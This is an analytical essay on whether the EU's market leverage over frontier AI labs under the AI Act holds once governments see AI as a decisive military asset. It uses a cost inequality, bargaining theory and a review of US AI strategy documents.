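# Market leverage versus strategic stakes when AI becomes a decisive military asset

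## Market access as leverage, and the argument that military stakes cancel it

Market leverage is the influence a government has over foreign firms because it can set conditions for selling in its territory. The European Union has an unusual amount of it because its consumer market is one of the largest in the world. Since 2024 the EU has applied this leverage to artificial intelligence through the AI Act, which binds American and Chinese developers once they offer their models in Europe. No European company builds the most advanced models, so much of the EU's bargaining power comes from its control over market access. Several analysts now argue that this leverage will stop working for the most advanced AI, because governments that believe AI can decide which state dominates militarily will let their companies lose European customers rather than let a foreign regulator hold those companies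 back.

Phone chargers show how this leverage works in ordinary trade. The EU made a USB-C charging port a condition for selling phones, laptops and similar devices in its market. A manufacturer could have given up its European sales or made a separate phone for Europe. Neither option was attractive, so the EU could influence products sold elsewhere without having to persuade any foreign government. *An export-control order in June exposed the real problem* (2026), an essay on Europe's dependence on American technology, points out that the rule shifted the global market.

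### The Brussels effect and its conditions

The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this pattern in *The Brussels Effect* (2012): EU rules spread beyond the EU because firms or governments elsewhere find it worthwhile to adopt them. In a later interview, *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021), Bradford listed five conditions for the effect. The regulating power needs a consumer market too large for firms to skip, institutions able to turn market size into working rules, and the political will to make those rules strict. The target of the rules must also be "inelastic", or unable to leave easily. Consumers meet this condition because, unlike capital, they do not move to another country when rules become a burden, so firms that want their custom must follow the local law. Finally, firms must prefer selling one version of a product worldwide to selling several, whether for technical,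 legal or economic reasons or because they want a uniform brand.

Bradford holds that market forces alone can spread a regulator's rules abroad, without coercion and even when great powers disagree. On her account, the stricter regulator prevails wherever the conditions hold. The argument about military stakes is an objection to that claim. All five conditions describe the regulator, the product or the firm, and none covers a home government that cares about the product for reasons other than sales.

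In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, published in August 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Siegmann and Anderljung used Bradford's conditions to forecast the effects of the draft AI Act. They thought parts of the law would probably spread abroad, both through firms and through foreign legislation. The rules most likely to spread were those for medical devices, some systems for managing workers and certain legal software, all of which the draft classed as high-risk, a category estimated at 5 to 15 per cent of the EU's AI market. Much depended on what they called early forking. If a developer has to change something basic at the start of development to comply with EU rules, it must maintain two versions side by side unless it sells the compliant one everywhere, which may cost less. They thought the rules might also spread through foundation models, the general-purpose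 systems on which other products run, because their developers would want anything built on them to pass EU rules by default. They treated leaving the EU market as a firm's own decision, based on profit. A firm might leave if compliance made its product so much more expensive or so much worse that European demand shrank and serving Europe was no longer worthwhile.

Later writers have been less confident in the Brussels effect, for different reasons. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, argues that AI is too uncertain for one regulator to set the standard, and expects governments to borrow from one another. The Centre for European Reform (2025), in *If the "Brussels effect" fades in tech markets*, attributes the effect mainly to factors within Europe, including its weight as the largest importer of digital services, so a decline would be Europe's own doing. Mok (2025), in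 *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, comes closest to the military argument, calling the effect relatively passive and finding it weaker for AI because the United States and China now put geopolitical competition first.

*Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, offers evidence on the other side. It cites a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of almost 3,000 companies. Nearly half of those that mention the AI Act in their disclosures are headquartered outside the EU, and more of them are based in the United States than in any other country. But only a handful of firms build the most capable models, so a sample that large consists almost entirely of companies that use AI rather than build those models. Mentioning the Act in a disclosure also doesn't show that a company has changed its conduct.

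### Deployment rules and development limits

According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, the Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also notify the Commission, assess and mitigate risks, and report incidents. The Act excludes AI systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. Verfassungsblog, a site for constitutional lawyers, traces this exclusion to the final stage of the negotiations.

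Most of these duties are deployment rules, which set conditions on how a model is documented, tested or sold in one market but do not affect its development elsewhere. A development limit slows, caps or changes the building of a model itself, wherever that happens. Examples would include a ceiling on the computing power for a training run or a compulsory pause.

The two overlap in places. Article 55, in Springlex's text of the Act (2024), obliges providers to mitigate risks from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. According to Commission guidelines quoted by the trade publication PPC Land, a model's life begins with its "large pre-training run", long before anyone sells it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also applies the duties to some models that a company uses only internally, if they are essential to a service for others or affect the rights of people in the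 Union. But Article 55 does not limit a model's size or abilities, and a developer that builds a model for its own country's armed forces and offers nothing derived from it in Europe falls outside the Act.

### The argument in four premises

In this section, a lab is a company that develops frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A decisive advantage is a lead large enough that its holder could prevail over any rival state. The strategic stake is the value a government places on gaining that advantage or denying it to a rival. The argument has four premises.

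1. Governments come to believe that AI can confer a decisive advantage.
2. Meeting a foreign regulator's demand would cost the lab's home government part of that advantage, or part of its power to deny it to a rival.
3. That government values what it would lose more highly than the regulator's market.
4. The government can make its labs act accordingly, or the labs already agree.

If all four hold, the lab leaves the market sooner than comply, and the threat of exclusion fails.

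Premise 1 is about what a government believes, so one that is wrong about AI will behave like one that is right, at least until it finds out. Premise 2 depends on what the regulator asks for. Providing a summary of training data would do almost no harm to a defence ministry, while a six-month halt to training could use up a six-month lead. Premise 3 compares the lab's revenue with the state's security, so the argument also needs premise 4. A lab whose investors want European sales may disagree with its government, which then needs both the legal means and the will to overrule it.

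In the strong version of the argument, market leverage over labs ends once AI counts as a military asset, and the EU cannot obtain even a copyright policy by threatening to shut a lab out of its market. In the weak version, the threat fails only for demands that affect strategic stakes. Limits on development do so almost by definition, and some deployment rules might too, though most do not. For example, requiring a lab to show a foreign regulator how well its model performs in cyberattacks is formally a condition of sale, but it could reveal something a government wants to keep secret.

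The strong version is hard to reach from the four premises alone, because premise 2 would have to hold for every demand, however trivial. It seems more plausible if a government regards frontier models as something like weapons and stops its labs from selling them abroad at all, because a regulator cannot threaten to exclude a product that nobody is offering.

Leverage can also fail because a government is afraid to use it. An opinion piece in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) described European policymakers' worry that Washington would answer their technology rules with tariffs or withdraw its security guarantees, although the EU made no concessions on those rules in that summer's trade deal. *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026), from the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, warns of a drift into "managed interdependence" in which the two sides have unequal leverage.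 If such fears keep Brussels from threatening to restrict market access, no lab has to choose between following its rules and losing the market. But a government can also retaliate to protect ordinary commercial interests, so such pressure is weak evidence that military stakes cancel market leverage.

### Who makes the argument

*In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025), an essay by the policy writer Anton Leicht for the site AI Frontiers, argues that premise 1 depends on what the great powers think they are racing for. If they expect a decisive military advantage, they will guard their best models and keep them from third countries. If they expect the prize to be economic, more like oil than like nuclear weapons, they will want to sell as widely as they can. A policy between these two is to trade access for allegiance, putting a customer's loyalty above its money.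 Leicht judged in July 2025 that neither Washington nor Beijing had settled on one of these policies, and read the Trump administration's plan of that month as a bid for market share. In *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers*, he argues that economic incentives are enough for countries without leading labs while AI remains mainly civilian, but that the trend is towards treating it as a security matter.

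Daan Juijn, director of research at the AI think tank Arq Foundation, has applied the point to the AI Act. He told the news service Science|Business in *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction* (2026) that the Act presumes American providers do not want to lose the European market. He doubts that presumption on commercial grounds, because the providers will have little incentive to go on serving Europeans if computing power becomes scarce. He therefore reaches the argument's conclusion without using its first three premises.

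Juijn also co-authored *Europe 2031* (2026), a fictional five-year scenario by a group of AI researchers, think-tank staff and investors, which has shaped much of the European debate. In the scenario, a jump in AI capabilities in 2028 breaks the tools that regulators use for oversight. The EU's AI Office, already in proceedings against two American developers, is unable to respond. In 2029 a shortage of computing power becomes critical, and the United States rations the use of frontier models by country. Most of Europe is placed in the second tier, where American cloud companies halve its allocation. The EU tries to use its strongest instrument of trade retaliation, nicknamed the "trade bazooka", but the vote falls short of a qualified majority. Two years later Washington demands control of ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of the machines used to print the most advanced chips.

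The story illustrates the four premises less directly than it first appears. The rationing begins with a shortage, and Europe never uses its trade weapon because its governments cannot agree to. The plot therefore leaves open whether Washington would have given up the European market if the EU had been united. The group does not offer the story as a prediction. In notes published with *Europe 2031*, it supports the Act's Code of Practice, a set of commitments for labs, and argues that Europe must secure leverage before it can do anything about AI's risks. Even so, the scenario gained some credibility two days after its release, when the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using its newest models. *Europe's doomsday AI scenario comes alive* (Schaefer, 2026) notes that the story had placed this kind of step in 2029.

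*Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written for the research institute RAND Europe and the nonprofit Centre for Future Generations, had made a more cautious version of the case the year before. Maximilian Negele also co-wrote the scenario, so the two works are not independent. The paper counts the single market, with about 440 million consumers and a GDP of some €18 trillion, as one of Europe's two main levers, along with ASML. Among its precedents is Switzerland, which obtained partial access to that market only by accepting the free movement of people. Labs would probably be open to similar bargaining, because by some estimates a single training run could cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, and American companies will need foreign customers to earn that back. In return for access, the EU might ask for assurances about the models it receives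 or commitments on computing capacity.

Negele and colleagues add that the more governments treat AI as a security matter, the less Europe can count on access to it. The Biden administration's short-lived limits on chip exports to 18 EU states showed that even allies are not guaranteed access. They conclude that Europe should bargain with its market while it can. Their position is close to the weak version of the argument, but they warn that the strong version may follow.

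An essay from the research organisation Forethought finds some commercial leverage even when the stakes are far higher. Its author expects superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, to give the United States a massive military boost. Yet a bigger market brings labs more customers and higher prices, and the more Europeans use frontier AI, the more it costs the labs to cut them off. The essay identifies America's need for allied chips and support against China as the main source of leverage, though its author expects allied leverage to shrink as the United States pulls ahead.

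### Critics of the race framing

Frederike Kaltheuner, an adviser to the AI Now Institute, has examined the premises of *Europe 2031*. The scenario works only if the best models stay well ahead of the rest and that lead is decisive. Kaltheuner cites estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI that the gap has shrunk from as much as one to two years in 2023–24 to three or four months. To restore a lasting lead, the scenario assumes that AI speeds up its own improvement and that Washington and Beijing both ban open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Kaltheuner objects that this treats open questions as settled. *Europe 2031* also proposes that Europe host American data centres in exchange for guaranteed access. Kaltheuner is more pessimistic, arguing that the guarantee would be worthless if Washington honoured it only when doing so required no sacrifice.

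Other critics object to describing AI as a race, because a race has a single ranking. If only first place counts, a rich market, skilled workers and industrial capacity matter only if they move a country up that ranking, and ASML, on which both superpowers depend, changes from Europe's strongest source of leverage into something for Washington to seize. Anyone who describes AI this way has accepted premise 3 before considering any of the revenue at stake.

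These objections weaken the scenario more than the argument. Premise 1 requires only that governments believe in a decisive lead, and a government can sacrifice a market because of a mistaken belief. The objections are stronger against premise 3. If competing models are only months apart, a lab that leaves Europe leaves its customers to the next supplier, which may well be Chinese. A government worried about its rival would have to weigh that as well as the lost sales.

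## A model of when a lab or a state gives up a market

A simple inequality can show how large a strategic loss must be before it outweighs a market, which the four premises alone cannot establish. The starting assumption is that a single decision-maker has a full stake in both the lab's profits and its country's military prospects. When a foreign regulator makes a demand, the decision-maker must either comply or leave the market for a year. The choice depends on five quantities.

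- π is the lab's yearly profit from the foreign market.
- c is the money cost of compliance.
- V is the value the home government puts on a decisive advantage.
- Δp is how much the chance of gaining that advantage falls if the lab complies.
- δ is how much that chance falls if the lab leaves, because foreign revenue no longer pays for research.

Complying costs c in money and ΔpV in military prospects. Leaving costs π in profit and δV in military prospects. The decision-maker therefore leaves when

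c + ΔpV > π + δV

or, rearranged, when (Δp − δ)V > π − c. The net strategic loss from complying has to exceed the net money gained by staying.

Economists who study coercion between states use a more general form of this idea, which Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025) call the participation constraint in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*. A foreign firm or government gives in to a demand only if refusing would leave it worse off, and the gap between the two outcomes is the most that the threatening power can extract. Their analysis deliberately leaves out military matters, which the terms containing V add here.

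### A worked example

The figures here are illustrative. A lab earns $7 billion a year in Europe (π), compliance costs it $0.2 billion (c), and its government values a decisive advantage at $5 trillion (V).

A duty to publish documentation does not slow research, so Δp is zero. Complying costs $0.2 billion and leaving the market costs at least $7 billion, so the lab complies. This holds however large V is, because the model multiplies V by Δp. The strong version of the argument therefore fails unless even paperwork creates some strategic disadvantage.

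Now suppose the regulator demands a delay in training that lowers the chance of a decisive advantage by 0.5 percentage points. With the advantage valued at $5 trillion, the expected loss is $25 billion. If losing European revenue does not harm research (δ = 0), leaving is about $18 billion cheaper than complying. If losing that revenue lowers the chance of success by 0.4 percentage points, leaving costs $27 billion and complying costs $25.2 billion, so the lab stays. If δ = 0, the two options cost the same when Δp is about 0.14 percentage points.

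Nobody can measure a probability finely enough to tell a demand that lowers the chance by 0.1 per cent from one that lowers it by 0.5 per cent, although the two require opposite decisions. In practice the choice probably depends on whether officials think a demand affects the country's lead at all.

### When computing power is scarce

Daan Juijn argues that a shortage of computing power would remove the labs' reason to serve Europe. In the model, the shortage would do this by lowering π. Serving customers uses chips, so a lab with more customers than chips can leave Europe and sell that capacity to someone else. A lab with spare chips loses its whole European profit when it leaves.

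Suppose the $7 billion of profit comes from $14 billion of European sales and $7 billion of costs. If customers at home will buy the same capacity for 90 per cent of the European price, the lab takes in $12.6 billion after leaving and loses only $1.4 billion. The break-even Δp drops to about 0.024 per cent. At 99 per cent of the price, the lab would lose less by leaving than by paying for compliance, so it would leave even if it had no military reason to.

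Clayton and colleagues find the same pattern in trade generally, where a threat to stop buying works when the seller has few other customers. Sanctions on Russian oil and gas achieved less than they might have because China and India kept buying.

At least one lab, Anthropic, was short of capacity in 2026. Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, describes shortages in the European afternoon, when users in both Europe and America are at work, and says Anthropic tightened subscribers' limits during those hours. In November the commentator Nick Patience cited a Futurum survey in which 62 per cent of companies using Anthropic's model Claude had run into usage limits or capacity caps in the previous 30 days.

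The daily pattern also limits resale. American customers would quickly take the capacity that Europeans use in the afternoon, but most Americans are asleep during the European morning. The lab would have to discount those hours or fill them with less urgent work. An average resale price of 70 per cent would put the loss at $4.2 billion and the break-even at 0.08 per cent.

The market for renting chips has loosened since the autumn. In October Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* (2026) described rivals forming alliances to secure computing power. A month later, rental prices for Nvidia's top chips fell by 10 per cent, the first monthly fall on record for most contracts. The figures come from the research firm SemiAnalysis and were reported in Chinese in 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). About 300 megawatts of the new supply had been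 rented to overseas customers until American export rules forced the owners to look for new tenants. That is close to the resale in this section's model, though the tenants were renting chips rather than access to a frontier AI model. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX rents out computing power, replied that only small clusters had become cheaper and that rents for large, fast-connected ones were still rising sharply.

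A 10 per cent discount may also be too optimistic if a lab brings all its European capacity home at once, because extra supply also lowers the price existing customers pay. If the lab already sold $30 billion a year at home and had to cut its prices there by 10 per cent, leaving would cost it a further $3 billion a year.

### What foreign revenue buys

The case for a large δ is that money turns into capability. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes a loop in which computing power produces better models, better models attract customers, and those customers' payments finance more infrastructure. Garicano and Grimm, in their essay *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe* (June 2026), think the leading labs are pulling away from the others this way, but do not assume the process will continue. They point out that Google sells chips to Anthropic, a direct competitor,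 because Anthropic is willing to pay more for them than Google's own lab.

That example also shows why δ may be smaller for a country than for a company. If Anthropic lost its European income and could no longer outbid its rivals, the chips would probably go to another American lab. Anthropic's position would suffer, but the United States might lose very little.

Labs can also raise money from investors. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson 2026), a study of Anthropic for the research organisation Epoch AI, concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to further growth in computing power. Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it listed its shares in November, more than eleven times the yearly European profit in the example. Investors pay for expected sales, including those in Europe, so permanent exclusion from that market would hurt a lab more than losing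 one year's profit there. But the δ of 0.4 per cent that reversed the result in the example is a demanding assumption, because it means that $7 billion of lost profit destroys $20 billion of strategic value.

When chips are scarce, δ shrinks further and could turn negative. Resale replaces most of the lost revenue, and a lab could also use the freed chips for research. 凤凰网 reports that Musk is looking for outside capacity to run the Grok model for its users, so that SpaceX can use the unrented part of its own Colossus 2 data centre only for training. A lab that stopped serving Europeans would free chips in a similar way.

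### Heavy use as protection

Garicano and Grimm see hope in Europe's dependence on American models. They argue that the more Europeans use these models, the more American companies lose if Washington restricts access, which makes restrictions less likely. They cite Nvidia, which was lobbying the Trump administration for permission to sell chips to China because the Chinese market matters so much to it.

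In the model, heavy use raises π, and the break-even Δp rises with it, so heavier use does give a market more protection. But to make the lab accept the half-point delay with δ at zero, European profit would have to grow from $7 billion to about $25 billion. If the lab can resell the capacity at 90 per cent, only a tenth of its European sales are at stake, and those sales would have to reach about $252 billion, eighteen times the starting figure. Heavy use protects a market well against demands and restrictions with small stakes, but much less against those that a government connects with military dominance, and less still when chips are short.

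*EU's AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2*, another response to the American restrictions of June 2026, suggests a different kind of dependence, in which American companies would run part of their computing in European data centres. A break with Europe would then disrupt customers in the United States, which would probably deter Washington more than losing foreign revenue. A chip shortage would help Europe in that case, because a lab couldn't move its computing capacity in France or Norway to the United States.

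Europe now has little computing power to offer. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts Europe's share of world AI computing power at around 5 per cent and projects a slightly smaller share in 2031, when the United States would have about 70 per cent. Even in the forecast's most ambitious alternative, Europe reaches only 15 per cent. The forecast also assumes that chip factories are already working at full capacity, so a data centre built in Europe uses chips that would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

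### The lab's money and the state's stake

In reality, π belongs to the lab and V to the state. A lab that cared only about money would leave when c exceeded π, which never happens in the example. The government loses only the tax on the lab's profits. If the tax rate is a fifth, an exit costs the treasury less than $1.4 billion, and a government that weighed only that loss against the strategic benefit would want the lab to leave once Δp passed about 0.03 per cent. When Δp is between about 0.03 and 0.14 per cent, the government would gain from an exit even though the country as a whole would lose.

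So the state needs a way to make the lab give up the market, and the simplest is prohibition. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, cite a June 2026 order as proof that the United States has both the power and the will to do this. The Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences before supplying its two most advanced models to any foreigner. Because the company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, it switched the models off for everyone. No European demand prompted the order, but the United States could use the same power in response to one.

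Prohibition puts the cost of leaving a market on the lab, which will lobby against it, as Nvidia did, while a subsidy puts that cost on the taxpayer. In the delay example, the state could pay the lab the $6.8 billion it loses by leaving and still have a net gain of more than $18 billion. The payment would also keep research going, so the earlier result that the lab stays if δ is 0.4 per cent holds only if the government cannot or will not replace the missing revenue. A subsidy might not replace everything the lab loses, since foreign customers also provide feedback and give investors a reason to expect growth.

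The third means is to retaliate against the regulator until it withdraws the demand, in which case nobody has to leave. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) traces a dominant country's power to its ability to coordinate threats across unrelated economic relationships. Washington could link AI rules to tariffs or finance. The EU could respond by threatening to restrict both access to its market and the supply of ASML's machines, but member states would have to agree on more than AI policy.

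### Security effects of trade

Gowa and Mansfield (1993), in *Power Politics and International Trade*, explain why a government may care about a sale that the seller regards as ordinary business. Trade makes both countries richer, and each can spend some of the gain on its armed forces. Trade with an ally therefore adds to a country's security, and trade with an adversary reduces it. In data from an 80-year period beginning in 1905, they found that alliances had a large effect on trade between pairs of countries, and that the effect was stronger when two powers dominated the world than when several did.

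The inequality leaves out what the sale does for the buyer, so it understates the cost of an American lab leaving Europe. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defence, so cutting off an ally could leave a gap in a shared defence. If that lowered America's own chance of a decisive advantage by 0.1 percentage points, it would add $5 billion to the cost of leaving, which is most of another year's European profit. In a sale to China, the buyer's gain counts against the sale, so the American government may want to stop it even if no regulator has made it difficult. A government that also wanted to dominate its allies would not count their strength as a benefit.

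### Why the parties may not strike a bargain

When a lab leaves the European market, it loses profits and Europeans lose a product they want, so in principle both sides should prefer some deal that avoids these losses. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from the same puzzle about armed conflict. War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so there are always settlements that both would prefer. One reason they fight anyway is that nobody can enforce the settlement. A state that is growing stronger cannot commit itself to restraint after it gains the upper hand, so its rival may prefer to fight while the odds are still good. German leaders in 1914 feared Russia's growing army, and a Russian promise to hold back in the Balkans would have been worthless once that army was ready.

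Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, generalizes this. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next exceeds the surplus the two sides save by not fighting. Let D be the increase in the rising state's chance of victory and d the share of the prize that war destroys. If both states care enough about the future, war is certain when D(1 − d) > d. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, for example, the condition holds only when D is more than 25 percentage points.

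Leaving a market destroys far less. In the worked example it wastes $6.8 billion of a $5 trillion prize, or 0.14 per cent, and Powell's formula gives a threshold of about 0.14 per cent for that share. On this reading, military stakes threaten market bargains so easily because breaking them off wastes so little of the prize.

The analogy is imperfect, since in Powell's model the two sides that bargain are also the two whose relative power is changing. Here the United States would be negotiating with the EU while losing ground to China. The EU could offer the United States money or concessions in exchange for a delay, but it cannot promise that China will not use the time to gain ground. If American and Chinese labs both accepted the delay, Δp might be close to zero, because neither would gain on the other. Each government would then need to trust that the other's labs had stopped. The EU can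 impose the same rule on both countries' labs only while both want to sell there, and if one side leaves, the other loses more by complying.

Small demands may get further than large ones. Powell describes a later model by Fearon in which each concession strengthens the side that receives it. As long as power shifts smoothly, the other side keeps conceding step by step and never fights. Bargaining fails only if a single concession shifts power suddenly. A regulator that asked first for test results, then for notice of training runs and later for short pauses might obtain more than one that began by demanding a six-month halt. But the target can refuse the first demand because it expects more to follow. Fearon's example is Finland, which refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union in 1939 because it did not trust Stalin to stop there.

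### Would the regulator carry out its threat?

So far the model has assumed that the EU would shut out a lab that refused, but exclusion also hurts Europeans. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, notes that competition may leave most of AI's economic value with its users rather than its developers. Suppose Europeans pay the lab $14 billion a year for something worth $28 billion to them. Shutting the lab out costs them the $14 billion difference, less whatever they gain from a substitute. The lab loses $7 billion, or $1.4 billion if it can resell the capacity at home. Unless the substitute is good, the EU loses more than the lab does.

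Opinions differ on how good the substitutes are. *EU's AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2* judged in June 2026 that GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, was five or six months behind the strongest American models and could already do most of the author's work. But it treats those months as decisive in cybersecurity, where an attacker with the better tool needs to find only one vulnerability. Garicano and Grimm make a similar point about finance, law and competition between firms, where a slightly better model can bring a much larger reward. If they are right, the threat is weakest against the labs that the EU most wants to influence.

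Announcing the threat more firmly would not help much. Fearon shows that a statement a government can make without sacrificing or risking anything is no evidence of resolve, because a bluffing government would say the same. German officials dismissed Russian warnings as bluster for this reason in July 1914. To be credible, a signal must involve a sacrifice or risk that a bluffer would not accept. For the EU, that could mean spending heavily on alternatives before any dispute begins, or making a public commitment that would embarrass its leaders if they abandoned it.

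The EU does have one reason to carry out a threat that would hurt it. If it backed down over AI, companies in the other industries it regulates might conclude that they could ignore it too. Fearon describes states fighting damaging wars to protect that kind of reputation. But the EU's members have to act together, and Garicano and Grimm expect some to give way under pressure, particularly in Eastern Europe, where governments rely on American troops to deter Russia.

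### The assumptions that carry the result

Small changes in c barely affect the break-even Δp. The table shows how it moves when the other assumptions change one at a time. The lab leaves the market if the demand's Δp is larger than the figure shown.

| Assumption | Break-even Δp |
|---|---|
| Original example, δ = 0 | 0.14% |
| V is $500 billion | 1.4% |
| V is $50 trillion | 0.014% |
| δ is 0.4% | 0.54% |
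| Lab resells capacity at 70% of the price | 0.08% |
| Lab resells capacity at 90% of the price | 0.024% |
| Exclusion is permanent, future sums discounted at 10% a year | 1.4% |

V has the widest range and is the hardest to observe, because no government publishes a price for military dominance. The length of the exclusion matters nearly as much. The example sets one year's profit against a strategic loss that could be permanent. If a single refusal cost the lab its European business for good, the loss would be worth about $70 billion today, and accepting the $25 billion delay would be better even if δ were zero. A regulator that repeated the demand for every new model would lose most of that advantage.

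A threat can also weaken before anyone uses it. Clayton and colleagues show that targets who expect a threat rearrange their business in advance, for example by moving production home. A lab that expects trouble in Europe can avoid long contracts there and build up customers elsewhere. Rewards prompt less of this preparation, because they make cooperation more attractive without making refusal more dangerous. This favours offers such as data-centre sites over threats of exclusion.

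The EU has more leverage than smaller regulators because its market is larger. *From Turing to Tomorrow* warns that companies might leave the United Kingdom rather than meet requirements they do not already follow, and says a Brussels effect is more likely than a London one. With the same c, Δp and V, a market a fifth the size of Europe's would have a break-even of about 0.024 per cent, the same as Europe's when the lab can resell at 90 per cent. A severe chip shortage would in effect reduce the EU's leverage to that of a much smaller market.

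The model also allows only two choices, but a lab may have a third. It could sell last year's AI model in Europe under European rules and keep the newest for customers at home and for its own government. Complying would then involve almost no strategic loss, and the lab would give up only the extra money Europeans would have paid for the latest version. The EU would keep its leverage over the products on sale in Europe but have little over the AI models that worry governments most.

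## What governments say advanced AI is worth to them

The public AI strategies of the United States and China describe AI in three ways, often in the same document. They present it as a weapon to keep from rivals, as a general technology that rewards whoever uses it most widely, and as an export whose share of the world market is itself a form of power. Only the view of AI as a weapon directly implies that a government would give up foreign customers, and the view of AI as an export implies nearly the opposite.

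### A weapon to keep from rivals

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with a statement by President Trump that new technologies such as AI could "reshape the global balance of power". The plan describes advanced computing power as a source of "novel military capabilities" and treats keeping it from adversaries as a matter of national security. It recommends tracking where chips go after sale, placing export controls on more of the parts used in chipmaking machines, and pressing allies to adopt American controls, with tariffs if necessary.

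These measures apply to computing power rather than to models. The same plan encourages American companies to release open-weight models, because these could become world standards and so have "geostrategic value". The government is unlikely to have regarded the models of 2025 as weapons if it encouraged companies to give them away. The June 2026 order on foreign access to Anthropic's newest models suggests that official thinking has since changed, at least about the most capable models.

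Members of Congress put the case for denial more bluntly. In November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced American chips. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, responded in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that such chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, which officials consider less of a threat. The restriction is limited to particular countries and uses. It shows that Washington will give up sales to an adversary, which is much easier to justify than giving up sales to Europe.

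### A technology to adopt widely

Elsewhere in the plan, the White House calls "limited and slow adoption" the main obstacle to benefiting from AI, especially in large organisations. It wants the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to regularly compare how far American and rival security services have adopted AI tools.

In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, applied this thinking to the armed forces in an AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race "for the foreseeable future" and that "speed wins". He told officials to accept that moving too slowly was more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what people intend.

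Most of Hegseth's orders aim to get existing technology into use. The armed forces must be able to field the latest commercial models within 30 days of public release. Military units must publish catalogues of their data within the department, and a board that meets monthly can waive internal rules that cause delay. One project gives three million civilian and military staff access to leading models. Another will use AI agents to help manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. Annett and Giordano report in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, has similarly said that the department historically used too little AI.

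The 30-day target bears on the argument's second premise, that complying with a foreign demand would reduce the home government's advantage. Because the 30 days start at public release, the Pentagon is planning to use much the same models as everyone else. A limit on development would hold back those models and so delay delivery to the Pentagon, whereas a European condition of sale that delayed a launch in Europe would not. Hegseth also wants to draw on the hundreds of billions of dollars that investors are putting into American AI. The armed forces therefore have an interest in the labs' revenue, including what they earn abroad. In the previous section's model, this interest raises δ, the strategic cost of leaving a market.

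Hegseth is less flexible about restrictions on use. The strategy gives officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services, and it tells the department to choose models whose suppliers do not restrict lawful military work. The department would presumably reject such limits from the EU too, since it rejects them from American companies. But the EU's AI Act exempts purely military systems, so this conflict may never arise.

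### Market share as the prize

The White House also argues that the country with the biggest AI ecosystem will set the world's technical standards and gain economically and militarily. It wants the United States to sell its full AI stack, from chips and models to applications and standards, to every country willing to join an American alliance. It says that failing to meet this demand would be "an unforced error" because those countries would turn to America's rivals. The Center for a New American Security, or CNAS (2025), described this as a marked change from the Biden administration, whose proposed worldwide limits on computing power had angered allies.

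The American AI Exports Program, which Trump created by executive order in July 2025, puts the idea into practice. Companies form a consortium and propose a package that covers everything from hardware to applications. Under the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), American officials present the chosen packages to foreign buyers. The call excludes Chinese companies and technologies, according to the law firm Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026).

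By July 2026 the programme had attracted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). David Fogel, a Commerce official, said this was three times the number expected and called the contest "a race America has to win" (IANS, *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race*, 2026). In November the department chose a first group of 33 packages. American diplomats will offer them from a "menu", and the companies get faster reviews of export licences and priority referrals for federal finance, according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). Since 30 November companies have also been able to seek support for single deals without offering a full package. Also in November, the department announced a partnership deal with Qatar that opened the way for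 tens of billions of dollars of chip exports (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026).

If officials believe in this policy, leaving Europe would be a strategic loss as well as a commercial one. In the previous section's model, δ would then include both lost research money and the influence America loses when Europeans build on another country's models and follow its standards. If losing Europe lowered America's chance of a decisive advantage by 0.5 percentage points, the break-even Δp would rise from about 0.14 to 0.64 per cent, and the half-point training delay in the original example would no longer drive the lab out. The strategic stake would then strengthen market leverage instead of cancelling it.

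How much this protects Europe depends on whether another supplier could replace the lab. If Europeans had no good substitute, they would probably return to American models when the dispute ended, and the United States would lose little influence in the meantime. That assumption is risky because Chinese developers could offer a substitute. *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), a commentary in Caixin, credits them with gaining global market share through low costs and open-source models.

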